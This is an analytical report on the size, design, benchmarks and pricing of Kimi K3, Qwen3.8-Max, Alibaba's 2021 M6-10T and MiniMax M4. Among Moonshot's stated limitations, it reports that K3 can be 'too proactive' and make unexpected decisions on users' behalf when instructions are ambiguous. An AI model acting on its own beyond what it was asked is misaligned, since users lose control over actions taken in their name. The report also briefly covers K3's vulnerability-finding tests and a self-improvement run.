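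For K3, the engineers changed the optimizer to Per-Head Muon, a variant of Muon. An attention matrix stores all 96 heads side by side, and ordinary Muon evens out the matrix as a whole, so the corrections for one head affect the update to another.

1. It accumulates corrections for the whole matrix, as before.
2. It cuts the accumulated matrix into one block per head.
3. It evens out the strengths inside each block separately.
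4. It puts the blocks back together and updates the parameters.

In the launch post for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot describes the benefit as "more adaptive learning at scale".

The image encoder, which turns pictures into lists of numbers, could also make training unstable. When the engineers started with an encoder that had already learned to match pictures with captions, the size of the corrections made during training spiked repeatedly. An encoder of 0.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch with the rest of the model, was steadier and did equally well on image tests. K3 uses all these techniques together, so its success alone doesn't show how much each one matters.

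### Long texts and many layers

Standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a running memory of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the memory as a grid of 128 by 128 numbers for each head. A fixed memory loses detail, so K3 uses a form of full attention in 24 of its 93 layers and Kimi Delta Attention in the other 69. Moonshot had already tried a similar arrangement in a model with one fifty-eighth as many parameters.

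Attention Residuals change how layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes the contribution of the earliest layers. K3 groups its layers into blocks of up to 12, and each layer can draw selectively on the summed output of earlier blocks.

### The claim of 2.5 times better efficiency

Moonshot says that K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. ArXivIQ traces the figure to scaling-law curves in the technical report that compare the two generations. On such curves, a 2.5-fold gain means that the new recipe needs about 40 per cent as much training compute as the old one to reach the same prediction error. The figure does not mean that K3 cost less to train than K2 or that it is 2.5 times as capable.

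Moonshot credits the gain to the new architecture in its model card, but in the launch post and the abstract of its report, *Kimi K3*, it also credits "refined training and data recipes". None of the three gives separate figures for architecture and data. Moonshot had earlier reported that a model with Attention Residuals needed 20 per cent less compute to match a standard one, a 1.25-fold gain. If that result holds at K3's size and the gains multiply, the other changes together account for a factor of two.

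The 2.5-fold figure compares recipes at equal performance, so it excludes the effect of K3's larger size. Estimating that effect requires the number of training tokens, which does not appear in the launch post, the model card or the abstract. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion, as it did for K2, the usual approximation gives 6 × 104.2 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 3.2 times K2's pre-training compute. Multiplied by the claimed efficiency gain, that would be equivalent to about eight times K2's compute under the old recipe, with extra computation contributing somewhat more than better methods. Developers often train larger models on more data, which would further increase computation's share. With just over 16 trillion tokens, K3 would pass the European Commission's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

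The efficiency claim is harder to check than the parameter count. The comparison is with K2, Moonshot's own year-old model, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the training data, which Moonshot has kept private. The company had a strong reason to look for such gains, because American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum earlier in the year, as Fortune (2026) reported.

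### Moonshot's own test results

Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but said it consistently beat the other models Moonshot had tested. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
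| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

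K3 came closest to the leading models in coding and web research. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of the nine coding tests on the model card and Fable 5 on three. It was weakest on difficult scientific questions, where it scored lower than some of the models it supposedly beats consistently. Claude Opus 4.8 beat it on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, with 49.8 per cent, and GPT-5.5 beat it on CritPt, with 27.1 per cent.

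Several comparisons are uneven. On 35 per cent of the SWE-Marathon tasks, Fable 5 triggered a "fallback", a switch away from its normal operation, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot also ran K3 on many of the coding tests in Kimi Code, its own software for giving a model tools and instructions. That seems to have helped little, since K3 scored 67.3 per cent on DeepSWE with a different program and did slightly better on Moonshot's in-house coding test with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Kimi Code.

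Moonshot lists three limitations in the launch post.

- K3 needs to see its own earlier reasoning. If the surrounding software fails to pass it back, or a user switches to K3 halfway through a session with another model, the quality of its answers can become very unstable.
- K3 can be too proactive. Its training emphasised long, hard tasks, and when an instruction is ambiguous it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions.
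- Users will notice a gap in overall experience compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The technical report also covers K3's hacking ability, which matters more for a model that anyone can download. In Moonshot's tests, K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. It was much worse at turning flaws into complete attacks, and failed in 75 per cent of the cases that required taking control of an operating system's core.

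### What open weights mean at this size

Anyone may download K3, but few can run it. The *Kimi K3* download consists of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, 1.6 terabytes in all. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the total would be 1.4 terabytes. The difference probably comes from scaling factors stored alongside the 4-bit numbers and from parts of the model kept at higher precision.

Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, joined by very fast connections. A larger group of chips can spread out the experts and serve many users at once, which makes each answer cheaper. Memory for the weights is a smaller concern, since 64 of Nvidia's H200 chips have about 9 terabytes, more than five times what the weights need. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a third-party compressed version, stores the experts at 2.5 bits per parameter and fits on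 one server with eight H200s, with room for a context of about 700,000 tokens. The lower precision may reduce accuracy.

The weights come under a special Kimi K3 License. In research notes on *Kimi K3*, a user called Diogenes points out that this licence is more restrictive than the MIT and Apache licences on the six software packages Moonshot released with the model. These include MoonEP and the code for Kimi Delta Attention, so other developers can reuse much of the engineering on easier terms than the model itself.

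Most users therefore reach K3 through Moonshot's API, a paid service that lets other software send requests to the model. At launch, a million tokens cost $3 for input and $15 for output, or $0.30 for input that the system had recently processed and stored. Moonshot says that over 90 per cent of input in coding work is stored input, which lowers the average input price to about $0.57. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price its model as a discount substitute for the leading closed ones. K3 can still cost less per finished task, because models use different numbers of tokens. By Moonshot's figures, K3 scored 4 points below Fable 5 on the in-house coding test at 38 per cent of the cost.

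Moonshot itself at first lacked the computing power to meet demand for K3, so it paused new subscriptions after the launch.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first model of the K3.1 series, on 23 October 2026. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3. About 104 billion are active, also unchanged, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Some reports implied that the new model was larger than K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) called it a 3-trillion-parameter model and Moonshot's largest yet. The company's announcement described it as "3T-class", a rounded category that Moonshot had also used for K3.

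The main change was in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The one architectural change 问舟 reports is that some of the full-attention layers now attend to only a selection of earlier tokens, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

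Moonshot reports clear gains on two of its own tests without an increase in parameters. On long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent. On a test designed to provoke false statements, the share of individual factual claims that were wrong fell from 23.4 to 8.3 per cent, according to 邹 (2026), in *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists the new model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 at launch. A "Highspeed" version produces text two to three times as fast for twice the price. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot released the weights in early November. They have a separate licence named after the model. Moonshot also closed the K2 series to new users at the end of October and plans to retire it by the end of December.

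## Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and its plans for 10 trillion parameters

By 21 July 2026, five days after Kimi K3's launch, the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, had previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). Alibaba launched the model, which is similar in size to K3, as Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. In September its chief executive announced plans for a model of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Alibaba's researchers had already trained a 10-trillion-parameter model in 2021, on 512 chips in about 10 days.

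### The size and design of Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba (2026) announced at launch that Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion (4.0 per cent) are active. It has about 14 per cent fewer total parameters than K3 and about 9 per cent fewer active ones, so the two models do nearly the same amount of arithmetic with their parameters on each token.

Qwen's model card lists enough dimensions to check these figures. In the usual design, each expert would consist of three matrices of 8,192 by 2,048 numbers, about 50 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.37 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. For each token, the router picks 10 experts per layer, which total 46 billion parameters across all layers. The other 49 billion active parameters are in the parts that every token uses, mainly the attention mechanism and one shared expert per layer.

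The design resembles K3's in other ways. 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* argues that the architectures of very large Chinese models are converging. Qwen3.8-Max uses full attention in 23 layers and Gated DeltaNet, the method that Kimi Delta Attention refines, in the other 69. K3 has almost the same split, 24 and 69. But Qwen3.8-Max has fewer, larger experts than K3 and lacks its Attention Residuals.

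### Open weights, price and unpublished details

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max late on 12 August, about two weeks after Moonshot released K3's. According to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), this was the first time Alibaba had released the weights of a Max model. Since 2024 it had published the weights of smaller Qwen models but kept those of its largest, the Max models, on its own servers. In 2025, for example, Qwen2.5-Max was available only as a paid service, while anyone could download the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

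The downloadable model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has fewer features than Qwen3.8-Max, the service Alibaba sells. It accepts only text, and users cannot turn off its step-by-step reasoning. The paid service also accepts images, can answer without reasoning first, and includes built-in tools. Its default limit is 1 million tokens, compared with an extendable 262,144 for the download. The benchmark table on the model card has a column for Qwen3.8-Max but no separate one for the download.

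*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the model's launch price as $2 per million input tokens, $0.25 for stored input and $6 per million output tokens. K3 cost $3, $0.30 and $15. The output prices differ by 60 per cent but the active parameters by only 9 per cent, so computing costs probably explain little of the price difference. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and may have accepted a thinner margin to win customers.

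When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, it had not published a technical report, described the model's training data and methods, or disclosed its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends). The model card, released later, still does not give the number of training tokens or the amount of training compute. Outsiders can therefore confirm the model's size but can only guess how much training it received.

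Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, its flagship of September 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025*. If Qwen3.8-Max was trained on the same amount, its pre-training took roughly 6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual approximation. That is about twice the European Commission's threshold for systemic risk. Training on about 17.5 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the threshold.

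### Alibaba's own test results

The model card compares Qwen3.8-Max with its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, and with three American models on 31 tests. The table shows some of the scores. Higher is better, and a dash means Alibaba reported no score.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 74.5 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
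| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 21.6 | 56.6 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 40.7 | 73.5 | 88.8 | – |
| PaperBench (rebuilding the code of research papers) | 64.8 | 93.0 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| Toolathlon Verified (working with many software tools) | 49.7 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 41.4 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
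| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 79.1 | 82.8 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 54.5 | 60.2 | – | 55.3 |

The technology news site The Decoder wrote that Alibaba's internal benchmarks put Qwen3.8-Max on a par with the best Western models. The full table supports that for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for Fable 5. Qwen3.8-Max beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 of the 28 tests with scores for both, lost on 14 and tied on one. It beat Fable 5 on seven of 26, lost on 17 and tied on two.

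Even the result against GPT-5.6 Sol is a little flattering to Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba wrote five of the 31 tests, and four of the 13 wins came on those five. The conditions also differed between models. On Terminal-Bench, for example, Alibaba ran its own model with Anthropic's Claude Code and took the other models' scores from published results. Alibaba lists Fable 5 at 84.6 on that test, but Moonshot's table for K3 lists it at 88.0. With Moonshot's figure, Qwen3.8-Max would lose to Fable 5.

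The table omits K3, although it was the model most similar in size and had been available for more than two weeks. Moonshot's figures put K3 ahead on all three coding tests that both companies list, by 88.3 to 86.6 on Terminal-Bench, 67.5 to 56.6 on DeepSWE and 81.2 to 73.5 on FrontierSWE. The two models are level on Humanity's Last Exam. Each company tested its own model under its own conditions, so the small differences mean little, but the gap on DeepSWE is hard to explain by test conditions alone.

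Qwen3.8-Max's gains over Qwen3.7-Max are very uneven. Its score rose by 35 points on DeepSWE and almost 33 on FrontierSWE, but only about 2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where there was plenty of room for improvement. Its GPQA Diamond score, which had little room left to rise, barely moved. Alibaba attributes the gains in practical work to reinforcement learning with more computing power and a wider range of practice environments, which would raise scores on long software tasks more than on factual questions. The card does not give the size of Qwen3.7-Max, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of a larger model from that of better post-training.

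### The 16-day coding run

Alibaba said that in an internal test, it told Qwen3.8-Max to build an agent framework that could improve itself. An agent framework is software that lets a language model use tools and carry out tasks. By the company's account, the model started from scratch and worked for 16 days. It collected user feedback, common developer practices and its own test results, then wrote code, tested and previewed it, read the logs and began again. Alibaba published the resulting program, oh-my-cli, on GitHub.

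Anyone can inspect oh-my-cli, but the launch announcement omits most of the information needed to judge the run, including its cost, the number of failed attempts, and how the program compares with similar ones. The 16 days are elapsed time, which depends on how quickly the model writes and how long the tests take to run, so a skilled programmer would not necessarily need 16 days for the same task. People were also involved, at least as the users whose feedback the model collected. The run is good evidence that the model can keep working on one project for a long time without losing track of the task, but weaker evidence about the quality of the work.

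In September Alibaba reported an experiment in which Qwen3.8-Max helped to improve itself. Over a month of automated runs, it designed training procedures, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors, completing 33 rounds. According to Alibaba's press release, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), the updated model's score on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. The release attributes the rise to training and post-training and mentions no change in size. It does not separate the model's contribution from that of Alibaba's engineers.

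### The plan for 5 to 10 trillion parameters

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced plans for larger models on 22 September 2026 at Apsara, the annual conference of the company's cloud business. According to Reuters' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026), Wu said Alibaba planned to train a new model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. Dunya News' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026) put this at roughly two to four times the size of Qwen3.8-Max.

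According to the press release, Qwen 4 is already in training, but the release doesn't give its size. It describes the next two series, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, as "projected to scale up to 5 to 10 trillion parameters". The subheading mentions only the upper end of that range, so someone who read it alone could easily conclude that Alibaba was about to train a 10-trillion-parameter model.

Alibaba gave no dates for Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5, though the same release gives dates for several other products. The Zhenwu V900, a new AI chip, is due for mass production in the first quarter of 2027, two new general-purpose processors are due in 2027, and Wu set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. The passage on Qwen also sets no goals for the amount of training data, the context length or the computation the models will use when answering. Alibaba's 10-trillion-parameter goal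 is therefore a direction for development without a schedule, though the chief executive stated it publicly and the company tied it to named products.

Alibaba's recent pace gives some idea of when such models could appear. Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, presented Qwen3-Max, which has more than 1 trillion parameters, at the Apsara conference in September 2025. Qwen3.8-Max followed a little over ten months later with at most 2.4 times as many. If Alibaba's flagship kept growing at that rate, it would reach 5 trillion parameters in about spring 2027 and 10 trillion around the end of that year. Two models are a weak basis for a forecast, and the step from 5 to 10 trillion may be much harder than earlier steps.

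The date of Alibaba's 10-trillion-parameter model will probably depend on hardware. Alibaba (2025) announced that it would go beyond its three-year, 380-billion-yuan ($53 billion) AI infrastructure investment programme. On 19 November 2026 Wu told investors that the company was training its next-generation Qwen model on chips from its semiconductor subsidiary, T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). T-Head's current chip is the Zhenwu M890, and its V900 and J900 are to enter mass production in 2027. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) quotes Wu as saying that expanding capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of long-term model development "more controllable". This suggests that chip supply limits the pace now, and that a 10-trillion-parameter model is more likely in 2027 or 2028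 than in the next few months.

Alibaba's chief executive described the company's plan on the record, but he was talking about models that will follow the one now in training. ByteDance's model was already being trained, according to unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times. Neither company has published how many active parameters its planned model will have or how much data it will be trained on, and Alibaba's own experience shows that both numbers matter a great deal.

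### M6-10T, a 10-trillion-parameter model from 2021

*M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Alibaba trained a model with over 10 trillion parameters, five years before ByteDance's reported project. Comparisons of that project with earlier Chinese models usually leave it out because they count only released models. Two members of the Alibaba team later helped lead the company's work on Qwen: Junyang Lin, one of the paper's two lead authors, who headed the Qwen team in 2025, and Jingren Zhou, the technology chief who presented Qwen3-Max.

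M6-10T is a mixture of experts with 48 layers and 10,240 experts in each layer. Each expert has two matrices of 1,024 by 9,984 numbers, or about 20 million parameters, so the experts together have 20 million × 10,240 × 48, or about 10 trillion. The team trained it on 512 of Nvidia's V100 chips.

Memory was the main obstacle. At 16 bits each, 10 trillion parameters take up 20 terabytes. The larger version of the V100 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 512 of them hold about 16 terabytes, too little for the parameters alone. Training also needs room for the corrections and the optimizer's running totals. The team could store part of the model in the servers' ordinary memory, which totaled about 48 terabytes, but moving numbers between that memory and the chips is slow and leaves the chips idle.

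Lin and colleagues avoided most of the delay by training a much smaller model and then enlarging it, a method they call "Pseudo-to-Real".

1. In the first stage, all 48 layers share one set of parameters. Each token still passes through 48 layers of calculation, but every layer uses the same matrices. The model stores about 209 billion parameters, one forty-eighth of the final number, and fits on 256 chips without any help from ordinary memory.
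2. Training adjusts the shared set. Each correction combines what all 48 layers would have changed.
3. At intervals, the engineers test whether it is time to switch. They enlarge the model and train it for a short while, perhaps half an hour. Then they go back to the small version and train that for the same time. If the error falls faster in the large version, they switch for good.
4. To switch, they copy the shared parameters 48 times, once for each layer. Lin and colleagues call this "delinking". Immediately afterwards the large model gives exactly the same outputs as the small one, because all the copies are identical.
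5. In the second stage, each layer receives its own corrections, and the copies gradually become different from one another.

The second stage did need ordinary memory, but the team limited the slowdown by moving only some of the layers there. In a trial with a 78-billion-parameter model on 8 chips, each training step took 89 seconds with every layer in ordinary memory and 45 seconds with half the layers there.

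Each training step for M6-10T took 14 seconds in the first stage, with the small model, and about 180 seconds in the second, with the large one. The whole run of 15,000 steps took around 10 days. At those speeds, the team would have taken roughly 11,000 steps with the small model, in under two days, and 4,000 with the large one in the remaining eight. Running all 15,000 steps at full size would have taken about a month.

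### How little training M6-10T received

The paper gives the model's size and the length of the run, but not the total training tokens or compute. The set-up implies an upper limit for each.

Each chip processed 8 examples per step, so 512 chips processed 4,096. In smaller experiments with the same method, examples were at most 512 tokens long. If that limit also applied to M6-10T, its 15,000 steps covered at most about 31 billion tokens, and the true number is lower because the first stage used half as many chips. By that estimate, M6-10T had more than 300 parameters for every training token. Moonshot trained K2 on about 500 times the 31 billion limit, or about 15 tokens per parameter.

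A V100 can carry out at most about 125 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 512 of them running without a pause for 10 days would perform at most about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the compute used to pre-train K2. The actual total must have been well below that, since the chips spent much of the second stage waiting for data.

### What the 2021 model could do

Lin and colleagues judged M6-10T only by how well it predicted text like its training data, and they compared it with two other models.

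The team first compared M6-10T with a copy trained at full size from the start. After about three days, the copy had completed only 1,300 steps, and its error was much higher than that of the model trained in two stages for the same time. This shows that the two-stage method saves time, but it doesn't show whether a larger model is better, because both models had 10 trillion parameters.

The second comparison was with M6-T, an earlier Alibaba model of 1 trillion parameters. M6-10T reached a lower error after the same number of training examples. But the comparison did not hold computing time equal, and M6-10T's slow second stage increased the time needed for each example.

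The paper contains no tests of M6-10T on practical tasks such as answering questions or writing summaries. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not determined whether the better predictions would help with such tasks, and they expected a model so large to be difficult to fine-tune.

Their smaller experiments give reason for doubt, because quadrupling the number of parameters brought almost no benefit, and with too little training the result was much worse. The team applied the same method to a model of 1.4 billion parameters and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. In a fixed amount of time, training at full size gave 26.8 and the two-stage method 23.6, but a model from the same team with only 350 million parameters scored 16.6. When the researchers trained the larger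 model for longer, it reached 16.5, but it still wrote slightly worse summaries of news articles than the small model, by the standard measure of overlap with summaries written by people.

### What is different in 2026

M6-10T shows that a company can reach 10 trillion parameters cheaply without building a highly capable model. The clearest evidence is the delinking step, which raised the parameter count 48-fold, from 209 billion to 10 trillion, without changing the model's predictions. The extra parameters became useful only as later training made the copies differ from one another, and that training lasted only about 4,000 steps.

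A developer could still enlarge a partly trained model by copying its layers or experts, as ByteDance may have planned to do. The technique is legitimate and can save a great deal of computing power, but it means that a parameter count alone is a very poor measure of how much a model has learned.

The large models of 2026 are built quite differently, as the published dimensions show.

| | M6-10T (2021) | Qwen3.8-Max (2026) |
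|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Layers | 48 | 92 |
| Width of the model | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Routed experts per layer | 10,240 | 512 |
| Parameters per expert | 20 million | 50 million |
| Parameters in attention | about 0.2 billion | about 40 billion |

The attention figures are estimates from the models' dimensions. M6-10T had four times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, but nearly all of them were in its many small experts. Its width was 1,024, compared with 1,600 for GPT-2 in 2019, so each token was represented by only 1,024 numbers, however many experts were available. Qwen3.8-Max is eight times as wide and has about 200 times as many parameters in attention, which every token uses.

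The amount of training has grown even more. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, over 1,000 times the most that M6-10T could have been trained on. Developers now also follow pre-training with extensive reinforcement learning, while Lin and colleagues reported only pre-training for their largest model.

Alibaba also had a different purpose for M6-10T, which it built to demonstrate efficient training and presented as a first step towards finding out what such large models could do. It sells Qwen3.8-Max to customers who can compare it with K3 within minutes, and they would quickly notice if a huge model had received little training. That gives Alibaba and ByteDance a strong commercial reason to train their next models properly, though they may not have enough chips and data to do so. If Alibaba publishes a model card for Qwen 5 like the one for Qwen3.8-Max, outsiders will be able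 to check the model's width and active parameters, but not how many tokens Alibaba trained it on.

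## MiniMax's 2.7-trillion-parameter model

ByteDance and Alibaba have yet to release models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, but one unofficial report from the same summer can now be compared with a finished model. In July 2026, The Information reported that MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, was preparing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model, called M3 Pro internally, and might release it with open weights as early as the third quarter. MiniMax released a model called M4 on 3 December, according to Liu (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. In its launch post, MiniMax gives the model's size as 2.74 trillion total parameters, with 66 billion active.

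### How accurate the leak was

The Information had the size right, since 2.74 trillion rounds to 2.7 trillion. The match is so close that M4 is very probably the model once called M3 Pro. MiniMax released it two months after the end of the third quarter. The Information had given that quarter as the earliest possibility, so its date was optimistic but not false. Even at release, MiniMax offered M4 only as a service on its own systems, without the weights.

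The size may have held up better than the date because it is normally final, and known to many employees, once the main training run begins. The release date depends on unknowns such as how smoothly training will go and how many chips will be free. Managers can change a model's name at any time.

One accurate leak is weak evidence about leaks in general. Nobody can check a reported size if the company abandons the model or never publishes its dimensions, so accurate leaks are easier to notice than inaccurate ones. The MiniMax case also lends little support to ByteDance's 10-trillion figure, because The Information gave a single size for MiniMax's model, whereas ByteDance had not yet settled on one.

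### From M1 to M4

With M4, MiniMax reversed its direction from 2025, when it followed M1 with a much smaller model, M2. MiniMax lists M1 at 456 billion parameters. M2 has half as many total parameters as M1 and about a fifth as many active ones, based on the figures in Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2025 | 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
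| Total parameters | 456 billion | 230 billion | about 428 billion | 2.74 trillion |
| Active parameters | 45.9 billion | 9.8 billion | about 23 billion | 66 billion |
| Active share of total | 10.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Context window (tokens) | 1 million | 197 thousand | 1 million | 1 million |

MiniMax advertised M2 as "compact, fast, and cost-effective" and attributed this to its small number of active parameters. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the company's technical report of May 2026, made the same case for the updated M2.7, describing it as competitive with much larger systems with about 10 billion active parameters. M3, which MiniMax released with open weights, was almost twice as large as M2 but smaller than M1. M4 has 6.4 times as many parameters as M3 and 2.9 times as many active ones.

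M4 is nearly as large as Kimi K3 but has 37 per cent fewer active parameters. According to 박's *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a detailed post on a Korean programmers' forum summarising the model's technical report, M4 has 68 layers, 64 of which contain experts. Each of those 64 has 384 routed experts and one shared expert, and the router picks only 4 for each token, compared with 16 in K3. If the experts hold nearly all the parameters, as they do in K3, each one has roughly 110 million, more than three times as many as an expert in K3. The four experts chosen in each layer then add up to about 28 billion parameters across the model, and the other 38 billion or so active parameters are in the parts that run for every token.

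MiniMax pre-trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens. With the same amount of data, M4's pre-training would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seven times M2's. The true figure may be higher, because MiniMax wrote at M3's launch that its new data system could supply on the order of 100 trillion tokens.

### Why MiniMax built a much larger model

M3 had disappointed. At its launch in June, MiniMax reported that it beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. But the public reaction was hostile, partly because of its pricing, according to *M4给MiniMax续命*, a commentary from TMTPost (钛媒体). In October MiniMax's shares fell below their IPO price, according to a headline listed beside Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026).

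Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder and chief executive, told partners at an event on 6 December that M4 resulted from a change of strategy, in which MiniMax decided that it was "first of all a large-model company" and rebuilt its organisation, technology and infrastructure. This account comes from DoNews' *MiniMax发布M4大模型* (2026), a short item that the site labels as machine-generated. The item also describes M3 as having performed poorly, but it is unclear whether Yan used those words.

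M3's disappointing reception probably didn't prompt the project. The Information described a 2.7-trillion-parameter model in July, only about a month after M3 came out, and the name M3 Pro suggests that MiniMax first planned it as a larger version of M3. The reception may instead have persuaded managers to give the project more people and chips, and perhaps to drop the old name. MiniMax gives a technical reason for the size in its launch post, arguing that larger models can solve more complex problems. The company also still offers cheap models. It released a new text model at a sharply lower price in October, according to another Caixin headline, and its website lists M3.1 Flash beside M4.

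### The key-value cache

MiniMax designed M4 around a shortage of memory. AI chips keep the data they are working on in high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is very fast but expensive and in short supply in China. The model's weights take up part of this memory, and the key-value cache takes up much of the rest.

To write each new token, a model's attention mechanism uses information from the earlier ones. In every layer, each earlier token has a key, which the model uses to determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to take from it. Recalculating all the keys and values for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so the system stores them in a key-value cache. Each user session needs its own cache, which grows with every token in the session, and when HBM is full, the chip cannot take on more users.

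M4 reduces the cache by storing 256 numbers per token in each layer, which all 128 of the layer's attention heads share and use as both key and value. With 68 layers, that makes 17,408 numbers per token, or about 17 gigabytes for a million-token session if each number takes 8 bits. M3's method stores four times as much per token in each layer, so the same session would take about 70 gigabytes with 68 layers.

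### Sparse attention

Even with a smaller cache, the model would have to process a million tokens at every step. M4 therefore uses sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only some of the earlier ones. MiniMax calls its version MiniMax Sparse Attention 2 (MSA2) and uses it in every layer.

1. The system divides the earlier text into blocks of 16 tokens.
2. A small, cheap part of the model, the indexer, estimates how relevant each block is to the new token. It uses a separate index of short keys, and it merges every four neighbouring keys into one to save memory and computation.
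3. The indexer picks 128 blocks, or 2,048 tokens. In a text of a million tokens, that is about 0.2 per cent.
4. The main part of the attention mechanism calculates exact attention scores for those 2,048 tokens and ignores the rest.

M3 also selected 2,048 tokens, but in 16 blocks of 128. Smaller blocks let the model pick out relevant passages scattered across a long text with less irrelevant text around them. In both designs, the indexer may miss a relevant block, and step 4 cannot recover anything that step 3 left out.

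### Moving the cache to solid-state drives

The system cannot delete the blocks that the indexer does not select, because a later question may make them relevant. MiniMax's storage system, MFlashKV, keeps the full cache on solid-state drives (SSDs), which are much cheaper than HBM but far slower. HBM holds only the index, the first and most recent blocks of the text, and older blocks that the model reads often. The index contains about an eighth as many numbers as the full cache, based on M4's published dimensions.

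An SSD would normally be too slow to supply data in the middle of a calculation, so M4 chooses the blocks for each layer two layers in advance. While the chip works through the layers in between, MFlashKV checks which of the chosen blocks are missing from HBM and fetches them. The block size also helps, because sixteen tokens of 256 8-bit numbers take up 4,096 bytes, which is exactly one page, the unit in which these drives read data.

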